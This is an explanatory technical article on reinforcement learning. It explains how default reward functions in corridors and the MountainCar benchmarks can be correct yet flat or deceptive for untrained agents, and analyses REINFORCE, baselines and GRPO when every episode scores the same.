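# Default reward functions that give an untrained agent nothing to learn from

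## Rewards, policies and the learning signal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a maze or a simulated robot body, and after every action it receives a number, the reward. It has to work out from these rewards alone which behaviour earns the highest total. Research environments usually come with a reward function, the rule that produces the rewards, and many people start training with this default unchanged. But a default reward function can describe the goal correctly and still give an untrained agent nothing to learn from.

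In an exercise in the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), a designer gives a maze-running robot +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, trains it for a while, and sees no improvement. The cause depends on when a run ends. If each run continues until the robot finds the exit, every run totals exactly 1, so the reward doesn't favour a faster escape, even if the designer wanted one. If each run stops after a fixed time and the robot never gets out, every run totals 0. In that case the reward describes the goal well enough, but the robot still has no way to tell a promising run from a hopeless one.

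A common choice for mazes, which the textbook also mentions, is a penalty of -1 for every step before escape. This makes faster escapes score higher, which the original reward failed to do. But a robot that never gets out still has nothing to learn from, because its runs all total the same negative number instead of 0.

### A corridor with a prize at one end

Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested several learning methods on a corridor. A simplified version is enough to introduce the vocabulary. The agent starts on one cell of a long row and can step left or right. Stepping onto the cell twenty places to the right of the start earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. Every other step earns 0. The attempt also ends after forty steps without success.

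A *state* is the situation the agent is in, here simply its cell. An *action* is one of the choices open to it, left or right. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state: "always go right" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin in every cell. An agent that tosses the coin is a random agent, and an untrained neural network often behaves much like one. An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish. The *return* is what the agent tries to maximise, the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the rewards that come later:

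G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ at 0.99, an agent that walks straight to the prize earns a return of about 0.83. One that arrives on the fortieth step earns about 0.68, and one that never arrives earns 0. Without discounting (γ = 1), both arrivals would earn 1, so the agent would again have no incentive to reach the prize quickly.

A *value estimate*, written Q(s,a), is the agent's current guess at the return it will get if it takes action a in state s. For an agent that always walks right, the true value of stepping right is 1 in the cell beside the prize, 0.99 in the cell before that, and so on, down to 0.83 at the start. An untrained agent's estimates often start at zero for every state and action.

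By the standard arithmetic of random walks, a coin-tossing agent finds the prize in about one episode in 690. If the prize is moved ten cells further away and the forty-step limit stays the same, the chance drops to about one in 1.3 million, even though the goal is just as clear. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) describes a harsher corridor, where only one of the two actions in each cell leads onward. Each extra cell there halves the chance that random behaviour reaches the end, and the agent gets no reward information until it first does so.

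### Two ways of learning from returns

Most learners use one of two methods, or a mixture of them. The more direct method adjusts the policy. The agent plays a batch of episodes, compares their returns, and raises the probability of the actions that preceded high returns. In the twenty-cell corridor, a batch of a thousand episodes will typically contain one or two arrivals. Those episodes have more steps to the right than to the left, so the policy shifts slightly to the right, the next batch contains slightly more arrivals, and the improvement compounds. In the thirty-cell corridor, a thousand episodes will almost certainly all return 0, so the agent has nothing to compare. According to Devidze, an agent without any reward signal cannot update its parameters and keeps acting at random until it happens on a nonzero reward.

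The other method uses value estimates. After each step, the agent moves its estimate for the action it just took towards the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. It then usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally picks one at random. The first arrival at the prize raises only the estimate for the final step. The next time the agent enters the cell next to the prize, the estimate for the step into that cell rises too. In the simplest version of the method, value spreads back towards the start in this way, one cell at a time. Before the first arrival, though, all the rewards and estimates are zero, so the updates change nothing.

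In both cases the agent learns from a difference, in returns or in value estimates, that favours one action over another. This difference is the *learning signal*. Whether a given reward supplies one depends partly on the learner. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), a mathematical study of the direct method, proves that a chain with a reward only at its far end can leave a learner using that method with almost no signal. It also notes that this does not make the chain hard for every algorithm. Algorithms that deliberately seek out unfamiliar states can solve it with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

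### Sparse, flat and deceptive rewards

The word "sparse", often used to describe unhelpful rewards, is too broad. A *sparse* reward changes only in a few states, typically at the goal. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) formally defines a reward as sparse if the share of all possible state transitions that give more than the usual, base reward is above zero but far below one. This definition doesn't depend on what the agent does, so the corridor's reward is sparse even for an expert who collects the prize every time, just as it is for a beginner.

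A *flat* reward gives the same return to everything the agent currently does. Flatness depends on both the reward and the policy, and a reward can be flat without being sparse. If the corridor's prize is replaced with a penalty of -1 per step, the agent receives a non-zero reward at every step, so the reward is dense by a count of non-zero rewards. It isn't sparse by Molinghen and Lenaerts's definition either, because no step gives more than the base amount of -1. But if the goal is thirty cells away, practically every episode of a coin-tossing agent runs to the time limit and, without discounting, returns exactly -40. The penalty becomes useful only when some episodes end early. An episode that finishes in thirty steps returns -30, which the agent can learn to prefer to -40. MountainCar, a small benchmark in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley, uses the same penalty.

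The original sparse reward can also become informative as the agent improves. Once the agent reaches the prize in half of its episodes, that reward gives about as much signal as a pass-or-fail reward can, because it splits the episodes evenly into successes and failures.

Molinghen and Lenaerts have evidence that the share of transitions that are rewarded is a poor guide to difficulty. They built a small grid world with 101 transitions, of which only the three leading to the exit are rewarded, and then disabled up to four of the unrewarded ones. Random exploration over 200,000 steps found the exit less often, although the higher share of rewarded transitions should have meant an easier task. The share rose only from 3.0 to 3.1 per cent, so the experiment shows only that this measure can rise when a task gets harder. Their second experiment is stronger evidence. It used a game in which several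 agents must get past lasers to reach an exit, and the default reward function gives nothing for crossing a laser. The researchers added a reward for each crossing (a form of reward shaping, which means adding rewards to guide learning) and delayed it by zero to four steps. By their count, the density of reward was identical in every version, but the agents learned better policies when the reward came sooner after the crossing.

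A *deceptive* reward does produce early differences, but they lead the learner away from the goal. *Go-Explore* (2019), a paper on games that are hard to explore, ranks deceptive problems as harder than sparse ones because their feedback is misleading rather than just rare. *Exploration by Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Agrawal, 2018) describes a corridor that gives a reward of 1/1000 at the near, left end and 1 at the far end. The agent starts right beside the small reward and cannot leave either end once it gets there. An untrained agent finds the small reward at once. A learner that adjusts its policy directly then raises the probability of going left, because those episodes are the best it has had. A learner that uses value estimates comes to estimate a small positive value on the left and zero elsewhere. Both have a learning signal, but it leads them to a thousandth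 of the reward available. Tang and Agrawal observe that when the corridor is long, an agent exploring at random has almost no chance of finding the larger reward.

The reward in that corridor is also correct, in that the policy with the highest return still walks to the far end. It is sparse too, since only the two ends give any reward. So these labels can overlap, though a reward can't be flat and deceptive for the same agent at the same time. Designers sometimes replace one problem with another. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes a robot that has to reach a machine somewhere in a building. Rewarding it only on arrival is sparse. Rewarding it for reducing its straight-line distance to the machine gives more frequent feedback, but can lead it into a dead end.

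### A correct reward and an informative one

A reward is correct if the behaviour with the highest return is the one the designer wants. Separately, it is informative if the returns an agent obtains, starting from its current policy, show which small changes would improve its behaviour.

How informative a reward function is depends heavily on the agent's starting policy, though its correctness does not. In the thirty-cell corridor, the coin-tossing agent succeeds once in 1.3 million episodes, while an agent that goes right three times out of four succeeds about once in 22. The reward and the best policy are the same for both, but the second agent can learn from the reward within minutes and the first may never start. Sutton and Barto write that sparse-reward problems are also problems with the agent's policy, which keeps it from encountering rewarding states often enough. *On the Theory of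 Policy Gradient Methods* gives the limiting case, in which a policy that never visits a rewarding state has a gradient of exactly zero, so no small adjustment registers as better or worse, however far the policy is from the best one.

Sutton and Barto's textbook gives two pieces of advice that can conflict. Early on, they insist that the reward should express what the designer wants and not how to get it. A chess program should earn reward for winning, never for capturing pieces, or it may learn to capture pieces and lose. Much later in the book, they write that success also depends on how well the reward "assesses progress" towards the goal. Both pieces of advice are sound, since the first is about rewarding the right thing and the second is about giving the agent useful information, but a reward given only for winning follows the first at the expense of the second.

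A flat reward is the extreme case of an uninformative reward, but a reward that varies can also be uninformative. Reddy and colleagues wanted a simulated glider to learn to climb on rising air. They first rewarded it at the end of each episode for the altitude it had gained, with a large penalty for touching the ground. This failed for episodes of realistic length. A reward at every one-second step that combined the vertical speed and vertical acceleration of the wind worked best. The failed reward was presumably not flat, because some flights must have ended higher than others. But it provided only one number for some 150 decisions made in turbulent air, which was not enough to identify the decisions that had mattered.

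Devidze draws much the same distinction under different names. "Invariance" means that a redesigned reward keeps the original best policies, and "informativeness" means that it speeds up learning. A reward given only for reaching the goal scores well on invariance but badly on informativeness. Informativeness is harder to define precisely. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) defines it as whether the immediate reward ranks the available actions correctly. Almost any goal-only reward fails this strict test, since every step but the last gives the same reward. In *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024) instead update the agent's policy once using the candidate reward, then score the new policy on the original task. This score changes as the agent learns, which seems right.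 But it relies on a good policy for comparison, which a designer facing an unsolved task doesn't have.

Research on language models shows that a correct reward does not guarantee learning. Developers often train these models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers according to what people are likely to prefer. They usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it puts in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the language model currently tends to write. The differences in score are then too small to change the policy noticeably, and a much less accurate reward model with larger differences can raise the true quality of the answers faster.

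They also proved that a reward model that gives clearly different scores to one language model's answers may give similar scores to another's, so no single reward model is best for training every language model. These comparisons assume a simplified policy, with one adjustable number for each possible answer, and exact gradients rather than estimates from samples. Experiments on ordinary language models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory. In some, training on a stand-in reward with a wider spread of scores worked better than training on the true reward.

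## MountainCar and its default rewards

In MountainCar, a weak car starts in a valley and has to reach a goal near the top of the hill on its right. The task goes back to a Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Efficient memory-based learning for robot control* (Moore, 1990). Singh and Sutton (1996) used a version of it in *Reinforcement Learning with Replacing Eligibility Traces* to test a technique for passing rewards back to earlier steps. Sutton and Barto attribute the exact form in their textbook to another 1996 paper by Sutton, and say only that Moore had studied a similar task.

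Most people now meet the problem as MountainCar-v0, one of the small test environments in Gymnasium, a free software library. The documentation page, the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car*, gives the rules. The agent observes two numbers, the car's position x (from -1.2 to 0.6) and its velocity v (from -0.07 to 0.07). It can push left, do nothing or push right, which we can write as a = -1, 0 or 1. At each step the program updates the velocity and then the position:

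v ← v + 0.001a - 0.0025 cos(3x)

x ← x + v

The term with a represents the engine's force, and the cosine term represents gravity. The car starts at rest at a random position between -0.6 and -0.4. Hitting the wall at the far left sets its velocity to zero. The episode terminates when the car reaches x = 0.5, and the library truncates it after 200 steps if the car hasn't got there. The reward is -1 on every step.

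### Why a direct climb fails

Gravity here depends only on the car's position, so the valley can be described by a potential energy. For a car of mass 1, and ignoring the small error from moving in discrete steps, this energy is

U(x) = (0.0025/3) sin(3x)

U is -0.00083 at the valley floor (x = -π/6, or about -0.524) and +0.00083 at the goal, so the climb takes about 0.00166 units of energy.

A car that pushes right all the way gains energy equal to the engine's force times the distance, which is 0.001 × 1.024, or about 0.00102. That is roughly 60 per cent of what it needs to reach the goal. It stalls at about x = -0.24, little more than a quarter of the way there, and rolls back. Even from x = -0.6, the permitted start with the longest run-up, it stalls near x = -0.15.

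The engine adds energy whenever it pushes in the direction the car is already moving, whether left or right. A car starting on the valley floor has to cover at least 1.66 units of track under power, but the direct route to the goal is only 1.02 units long, so the car has to drive away from the goal first, up the left slope. One backward run from the floor is not quite enough, because the car only reaches about x = -0.81, and full throttle from there to the goal supplies 0.00131 units of energy when the climb requires 0.00138. With one more swing, the car has more than enough energy.

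"Always push the way the car is moving" is therefore enough to solve the task. The difficulty is that the first part of any solution takes the car further from the goal, and the default reward says nothing about whether it was worth doing. (The car's total energy would be a much better measure of progress than its position, and a later section uses it as one.)

### Every failed episode scores -200

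A failed episode lasts 200 steps and earns -1 at each, so it scores -200. A car that never leaves the valley floor gets the same score as one that climbs to x = 0.49 and rolls back, or one that reaches the goal on the 200th step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, all of these episodes still have the same return, about -86.6. The agent can score better only by reaching the goal before the 200th step.

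Random actions hardly ever get the car up the hill. A push can speed the car up or slow it down, and pushes chosen independently at each step mostly cancel, so the car's energy tends to rise only slowly. When the three actions are equally likely, the average gain per step is half the mean squared change in velocity, ½ × ⅔ × 0.001², or a third of a millionth. After 200 steps this comes to about 0.00007, roughly 4 per cent of the energy needed for the climb. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026), which uses MountainCar-v0 to test exploration, also explains that random actions cancel out the car's momentum and trap it at the bottom of the valley.

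The reward is therefore flat for an agent that acts at random. It is also correct, since the car that reaches the goal soonest gets the highest return.

### What the time limit contributes

Nearly all random episodes get the same return because the 200-step limit ends them before they reach the goal. With the same penalty but no limit, an episode would end only at the goal, and its return would be minus the number of steps taken, so two random episodes would almost never score the same. The agent could learn from these differences, but it would need very long episodes to do so. By the energy arithmetic above, a random agent would take at least 5,000 steps on average to reach the goal, and probably many more, because the left wall stops any car that hits it. Sutton and Barto's agent, which learns the task with the same penalty, had no such limit and was still in its first episode at step 428.

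The limit also raises the question of how a learner should treat an episode that ran out of time. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish limits that are part of the task, where the agent should do as well as it can before time runs out, from limits that are only a convenience for training, where the task would otherwise go on.

The difference matters to a learner that uses value estimates, because its updates normally include the discounted value of the next state. After a step that truly ends the task, there is no next state to include, so the learner moves its estimate towards the reward alone. If the program treats truncation as a true ending, the target for the last step of a failed episode is just −1, although the car is still in the valley with the whole climb ahead of it. The agent observes only position and velocity, not elapsed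 time, so the same state gets two conflicting targets and its estimate settles between them.

To calculate the size of the error, suppose that an agent has never reached the goal, its value estimates are the same everywhere, one update in 200 comes from a truncated step, and γ is 0.99. If truncation counts as an ending, the estimate V satisfies V = -1 + 0.99 × (199/200) × V, which gives about -67. If the agent still counts the next state's value at truncation, V settles at -100, the correct discounted return for never finishing. The second treatment is more accurate, but the reward is just as flat, because the estimate is still the same for all three actions. In either case, a learner that compares only complete returns gets -200 from every failed episode.

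Handling truncation correctly helps more once the agent has some idea of where the goal is. At step 200, a car moving fast near the top of the left-hand slope is in a far better position than one at rest at the bottom. An agent can learn from that difference if it counts the value of the last state, but not if it treats truncation as termination.

Pardo and colleagues tested the two treatments of timeouts in a grid world with MountainCar's reward of -1 per step and its limit of 200 steps. Their agent kept a table of value estimates and also relearned from a store of past steps. When it treated timeouts as endings, its performance got worse quickly as the store grew. When it kept counting the next state's value, it learned much faster and the size of the store made almost no difference. These results are averages over 30 runs. They concern learning speed in a world where the agent does find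 the goal, so they don't suggest that handling timeouts this way would get an untrained car up the hill for the first time.

If the time limit is part of the task, Pardo and colleagues recommend adding the remaining time to what the agent observes. In MountainCar this would remove the conflicting targets, but the values would still be flat. With k steps left and no chance of reaching the goal, every action is worth exactly -k without discounting.

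### Ten thousand networks that never learn

In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) measured how often an agent would solve MountainCar by luck, without any training. They drew the weights of a small neural network at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, let the network control the car for 20 episodes, and recorded its average score. They did this with 10,000 networks for each of three architectures: one with no hidden layer (a linear model), one with a single hidden layer of four units, and one with two such layers. They then repeated the experiment with bias units, which add a constant to each neuron's input.

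| Network | Without bias units: best average (99.9th percentile) | With bias units: best average (99.9th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | -120.2 (-144.2) | -158.1 (-200.0) |
| One hidden layer | -137.7 (-147.6) | -136.3 (-200.0) |
| Two hidden layers | -123.3 (-149.2) | -139.4 (-200.0) |

With bias units, the 99.9th percentile stayed at -200 for every architecture, so at most about ten networks in each group of 10,000 scored better than a car that never moves. Oller and colleagues point out that if a fraction p of the networks reaches a given score, it takes 1/p draws on average to find one. Finding a network that scores above -200 would therefore take at least 1,000 draws on average, or 20,000 episodes.

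Oller and colleagues ran the same procedure on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns a point for every step it keeps the pole up, to a maximum of 200. They call the task trivial because over 3 per cent of the random linear networks averaged more than 195, the score that counts as solving it, so about 33 draws would be enough to find one. CartPole also gives partial credit. When they ranked the networks by average score, the scores rose smoothly, so a learner can improve a little at a time. Scores also rose smoothly, after an easily reached rank, in every other environment they tested except MountainCar, where they found a "large plateau of minimal scores". They conclude that MountainCar needs methods that explore well.

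In each group of networks without bias units, however, around ten or more networks averaged better than -150, and the best linear one averaged -120. None reached -110, the score that Oller and colleagues count as solving MountainCar, but these networks clearly got up the hill in many of their episodes. So whether a network has bias units, an apparently minor design choice, can determine whether the reward is flat. Oller and colleagues report this effect as a surprise and don't explain it. A likely reason is that a good policy chooses which way to push based on the car's velocity, which is never larger than 0.07. A random bias of ordinary size easily outweighs such a small input, and the network then pushes the same way whatever the car is doing.

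### Fixed networks and random actions

A random network can drive up a hill that random actions practically never climb because its weights stay fixed from one step to the next. It responds the same way whenever the car is in the same state, and similarly in similar states, so its pushes tend to last. For small swings, the car takes about 73 steps to roll from one side of the valley to the other and back. A network that happens to push in the direction the car is moving adds energy throughout every swing. The network's rule for choosing actions is picked at random, but some of the possible rules are good ones. An agent that chooses afresh at every step would have to pick the right action dozens of times in a row by chance to do the same.

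A random policy can also hold each action for several steps. In *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, Nuijten and de Vries (2026) tested a policy that chose at random between full throttle left and full throttle right and held each choice for ten steps. It reached the goal region in 72 per cent of its episodes. Their version of the task had a stronger engine and episodes of 400 steps, so the figure doesn't carry over to MountainCar-v0, but most of the effect comes from holding the actions. By the arithmetic above, holding a random push for ten steps makes the average energy gain roughly ten times larger. Nuijten and de Vries conclude that reaching the goal once in MountainCar does not show that an agent explores cleverly, since persistent random actions can also reach it.

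Noise that persists from one step to the next has to match the timing of the task. In *How does the type of exploration-noise affect returns and exploration*, Hollenstein, Saveriano and colleagues (2021) ran purely random policies in continuous-action MountainCar, using either independent noise at each step or correlated noise, in which each value stays close to the one before. Correlated noise covered only slightly more of the state space, and the strength of the noise appeared to matter more than its type. One possible reason is that, with the common default settings, correlated noise drifts over several hundred steps, much more slowly than the car swings. Independent noise used far more effort for similar coverage, though, and effort reduces reward in the continuous version.

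### When standing still is the best failure

The continuous version has a different default reward. According to the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous*, the agent chooses a push a between -1 and 1, loses 0.1 × a² at each step, and receives +100 for reaching the goal, which is at x = 0.45 in this version. The engine is 50% stronger than in the discrete version, but a direct climb from the valley floor still fails because it requires 0.00165 units of energy and the engine supplies only about 0.00146.

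The returns of failed episodes now differ. An agent that stands still scores 0, while one that pushes at random is penalized for every push, so its total penalty depends on the length of the episode. Gymnasium truncates this version after 999 steps rather than 200. If the agent draws each push uniformly from -1 to 1, the average squared push is 1/3, which gives a penalty of 0.033 per step and about 33.3 over a failed episode. With the other version's 200-step limit, the total would be only 6.7. The older wiki page, Gym's *MountainCarContinuous v0*, mentions no limit and only suggests that adding one might be a good idea, so a quoted figure is hard to interpret without knowing which version it came from.

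This reward is deceptive in the sense of the previous section. A random agent that halves the size of its pushes improves its average return from -33.3 to about -8.3, and one that stops pushing gets 0. Each change raises the return but makes the agent less likely to reach the goal, because the energy it gains from random pushes also falls with the square of their size. Occasional successes make little difference. An agent that reached the goal in one episode out of a hundred would gain an average of about one point per episode from the bonus and lose about 33 to the penalty for pushing. Random pushing would have to succeed in roughly a third of episodes to match the return from doing nothing.

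The reward is nevertheless correct. Even full throttle for 999 steps loses only 99.9 points, so any car that reaches the target finishes above zero and scores higher than every car that fails. But according to the wiki page, an agent that doesn't reach the target soon enough will learn that "it is better not to move". The page also describes this reward as unusual, since most published work rewards reaching the target as fast as possible.

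A time penalty would not remove the incentive to stand still. The Farama Foundation's *MO-Mountaincarcontinuous*, a variant for research on conflicting goals, gives the agent two separate rewards: -1 per step and the negative of the squared force it applies. If a designer added the two together, all failed episodes of the same length would receive the same time penalty, and a car that stood still would still score highest among them because it used no force.

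This outcome was common among the random networks that Oller and colleagues tested. In the continuous version, none of the 10,000 linear networks, with or without bias units, averaged above zero. The best score was just below zero, which is what a car earns by using almost no throttle. Larger networks sometimes did much better. With two hidden layers and no bias units, the best network averaged 96.1 and the 99.9th percentile was 73.5. But with bias units, the 99.9th percentile was zero for all three architectures.

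Training can leave an agent with a worse policy than acting at random. *PC-PG* (2020) reports experiments in which an agent trained with PPO, a widely used method that adjusts the policy directly, quickly learned to do nothing and never escaped from that policy. In *GEP-PG*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) tested DDPG, which trains a policy and value estimates together, running 1,000 trials for each of two ways of adding random variation. The agent reached the goal within 50,000 steps in 22 per cent of trials when noise was added to its actions, and in 42 per cent when noise was added to the network's weights, which makes the variation more consistent over time.

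Colas and colleagues compared DDPG with a method that ignores the reward while it explores. This method starts by trying out whole policies drawn at random, and it reached the goal after about 3,900 steps on average with linear policies and 3,800 with a larger network. That is fewer than four full episodes, and the policies were usually still essentially random at that point. The researchers infer that the task is simple for an algorithm that isn't "blinded by the reward feedback", and that DDPG does badly because its updates before the first success push it in the wrong direction.

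That explanation fits the reward, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because the two methods also explore differently. A cleaner test would run DDPG's own noise with learning switched off. It is also unclear why linear policies reached the goal so quickly for Colas and colleagues when none of Oller and colleagues' linear networks averaged above zero. The two studies presumably scaled the inputs differently. With raw velocity as input, a linear network with weights of ordinary size hardly reacts to the car's motion, so it can't build up speed.

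## Policy-gradient learners when every episode scores the same

Every failed MountainCar episode returns -200. If every episode in a batch fails, a policy-gradient learner, which adjusts its policy directly, either leaves the policy unchanged or changes it at random, depending on how it computes the update.

### The REINFORCE estimate

Most policy-gradient methods build on REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. Let θ stand for the policy's adjustable parameters, P(τ) for the probability that the current policy produces the episode τ, and R(τ) for that episode's return. The policy's average return is then

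J(θ) = Σ P(τ) R(τ)

where the sum runs over all possible episodes. The gradient, ∇J, lists how fast J changes as each parameter changes, and the learner tries to take a small step in that direction. The return of a given episode doesn't depend on θ, so only the probabilities change. Since ∇P = P ∇log P,

∇J = Σ P(τ) R(τ) ∇log P(τ)

This is an average over episodes, so the learner can estimate it by playing some. P(τ) is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they don't depend on θ. What remains is

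S(τ) = ∇log P(τ) = Σ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)

where π(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to the action taken at step t. S(τ) is the *score direction* of the episode, the change in the parameters that would make its actions more likely. REINFORCE plays a batch of episodes and moves θ along the average of R(τ) S(τ).

Now suppose that every episode returns the same number, C. Then

∇J = C Σ P(τ) ∇log P(τ) = C Σ ∇P(τ) = C ∇(Σ P(τ)) = C ∇1 = 0

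The probabilities of all episodes add up to 1 whatever θ is, so the expected gradient is zero for any C, whether the agent receives a penalty at every step or never receives anything.

### With and without a baseline

The learner has only a sample of episodes, however, so its update, C times their average score direction, is rarely exactly zero unless C is zero. For example, a MountainCar agent might ignore its observations and push right with probability 1/(1 + e^(-θ)) and left otherwise. At θ = 0 the two pushes are equally likely, and each push right adds ½ to the score direction while each push left subtracts ½. Over 200 steps the two counts typically differ by about 14, so the score direction has a size of about 7. With a return of -200 and a step size of 0.001, a single episode moves θ by about 1.4, and the agent then pushes right either 80 or 20 per cent of the time. Averaging over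 64 episodes cuts the typical change to 0.18, which gives 54 or 46 per cent, but the next batch adds another random change. In a larger network these changes might by luck produce a policy that climbs the hill, but the updates don't favour such a policy.

Most learners reduce the noise by subtracting a number b, the *baseline*, from each return before multiplying by the score direction. The score direction averages to zero, so subtracting a fixed number leaves the expected gradient unchanged. But if b equals C, then R - b is zero for every episode, and so is the update.

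It can be hard to make a baseline match the return exactly. Many programs multiply each action's term only by the rewards that follow it, because an action can't affect earlier ones. In a failed MountainCar episode, those rewards add up to -(200 - t) once t steps have passed. The agent doesn't observe the elapsed time, so a learned baseline can't cancel this sum exactly, and some noise remains.

The baseline also affects which action the learner settles on. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) compared a higher and a lower baseline that produce the same variance, using a choice between three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. Some of the 15 runs with the lower baseline settled on the second-best action, while every run with the higher one reached the best. When the reward exceeds the baseline, the update makes the sampled action more likely regardless of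 its quality, and the agent then samples it again. Chung and colleagues call this "committal" behaviour.

These runs used the natural policy gradient, which rescales each update according to its effect on the action probabilities. In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) proved that with positive rewards and no baseline, this variant has some chance of converging to any action, however poor. The ordinary gradient converges to the best action in probability, at least in their simplified setting with a single state and noise-free rewards.

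Both studies gave the actions different rewards, which moved the policy somewhat towards good actions. A flat reward doesn't do this. If it is positive and the learner uses no baseline, each update raises the probability of the actions the agent has just taken. MountainCar's negative returns lower that probability, which makes the agent less likely to settle on one action but no more likely to find the goal.

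### Scoring each attempt against its group

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a method common in language-model training, takes its baseline from the batch itself. The learner makes several attempts at the same task and gives attempt i the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ - mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

The mean and standard deviation are those of the group's returns, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. GRPO uses the same advantage for every step of an attempt. If all the attempts in a group have the same return, every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change. This happens, for example, when a language model fails every attempt at a problem that is far too hard for it.

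*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) analyzes a case where a model answers a question three times and earns 1 for each answer that agrees with the majority. With plain REINFORCE, the average change in the policy comes entirely from groups in which all three answers agree, and so all earn 1. Those groups contribute nothing with GRPO, or when the group's mean reward is used as a baseline.

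Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies rare successes. If one attempt in 64 returns 1 and the rest return 0, the success gets an advantage of about 7.9, compared with 0.98 from subtracting the mean alone. But the division also amplifies unhelpful differences. In continuous MountainCar, an agent that pushes at random loses about 33 points per failed episode, with a standard deviation of only about one point. Making these differences fifty times larger would not change the weight GRPO gives them, so the incentive to stand still always produces a full-sized update.

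GRPO has done poorly on control tasks of this kind. In *Learning Without Critics?*, De Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025) tested it on five, including continuous MountainCar, using groups of eight episodes from parallel copies of the environment. PPO, which uses a learned value estimate as its baseline, did substantially better on all but CartPole. The researchers think methods without such an estimate depend on episodes that can end early, because early endings separate good episodes from bad ones. That would fit MountainCar, where only an early ending changes the return. But their main evidence comes from a simulated running robot whose episodes never end early. Its reward isn't flat, so other causes are possible.

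### When one episode in ten thousand succeeds

Suppose now that an episode returns 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability of success under the current policy. The failures drop out of the sum for the gradient, leaving

∇J = p × (average score direction of the successful episodes)

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves an equivalent result, that the average on the right is the gradient of log p. MountainCar's penalty behaves similarly. Adding 200 to every return doesn't change the gradient, and it makes each return equal to the episode's number of unused steps, which is zero for every failure.

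Even an exactly calculated gradient contains the factor p. In the corridor with a prize twenty cells away, let a single parameter θ set the probability of stepping right in every cell, and ignore discounting. Every successful episode contains exactly twenty more steps to the right than to the left, so for a coin-tossing agent its score direction is 10. The gradient is 10/690, or about 0.014. With the prize thirty cells away, it is 15/1,300,000, or about 0.00001. With exact gradients and a step size of 1, the agent would start to reach the prize regularly after about ten updates in the shorter corridor and several thousand in the longer one.

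Learning is harder still in practice, because real learners have to estimate the gradient from samples. Suppose that p = 0.0001 and each batch has 64 episodes. The chance that a whole batch fails is 0.9999⁶⁴, or about 99.4 per cent. The agent needs 10,000 episodes on average, or about 156 batches, to see one success, and there is a 37 per cent chance that it sees none in that time. When a batch contains one success, the update is about 156 times as large as the exact gradient, because one success in 64 gives an estimated success rate of 1.6 per cent. The updates are right on average, but most are zero and a few are large. Each large update is based on one successful episode and reinforces everything the agent did in it, useful or not.

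With MountainCar's penalty and no baseline, the updates are only noise during the long stretches without a success. Measured in units of the typical size of an episode's score direction, the random changes over 156 batches add up to about 310, while the one successful episode contributes about 0.8 if it saves 50 steps.

Some methods give rare successes more weight. According to *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, GRPO's division by the standard deviation multiplies the gradient by 1/√(p(1 - p)), where p is the probability of success. With very large groups, this factor is 100 when p = 0.0001. With groups of 64, it is only about 8, because groups without a success still contribute nothing.

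The same paper proposes dividing the update by the number of successes instead of the number of attempts. As the number of attempts grows, this approaches the gradient of log p, which doesn't have the factor p. In one experiment, an image classifier earned 1 for naming the right class and 0 otherwise. Starting from a low success rate, REINFORCE made no meaningful progress, even with a very large number of attempts per image. The new method learned from the same kind of feedback and, given enough attempts, closely matched ordinary supervised training. But it also makes no update when every attempt fails. For an experiment on mazes, the researchers first trained their model briefly on examples so that it would sometimes succeed.

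### A gradient that shrinks exponentially

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* puts a figure on how fast the gradient shrinks as the goal moves away. Its chain has H + 2 states with four actions in each. The agent earns a reward only if it always takes one particular action, as *MADE* (2021), a paper on exploration that reuses the chain, describes it. If the policy gives that action a probability below ¼ in every state, then for long enough chains the exact gradient is no larger than

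(1/3)^(H/4)

For H = 600 this is less than 10⁻⁷¹, although the policy's value is at least 75 below the best possible. Such a gradient would round to zero in the 32-bit arithmetic commonly used to train neural networks. The same bound holds for many of the higher derivatives, so a learner that also measured the curvature of J would find no direction to follow either.

Choosing a better starting policy doesn't solve the problem in general, because for any fixed starting probabilities, relabeling the actions can produce a chain in which the necessary action starts out unlikely. The learner also can't tell from a tiny gradient whether it is stuck, because the gradient also vanishes when the policy is nearly optimal.

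On this chain, *MADE* compared a learner that follows the gradient of the default reward alone with versions that add an exploration term to what the agent maximises. The added term has its own gradient, and the paper's proposed version converged quickly to the best policy.

### Zero collapse in a repeated auction

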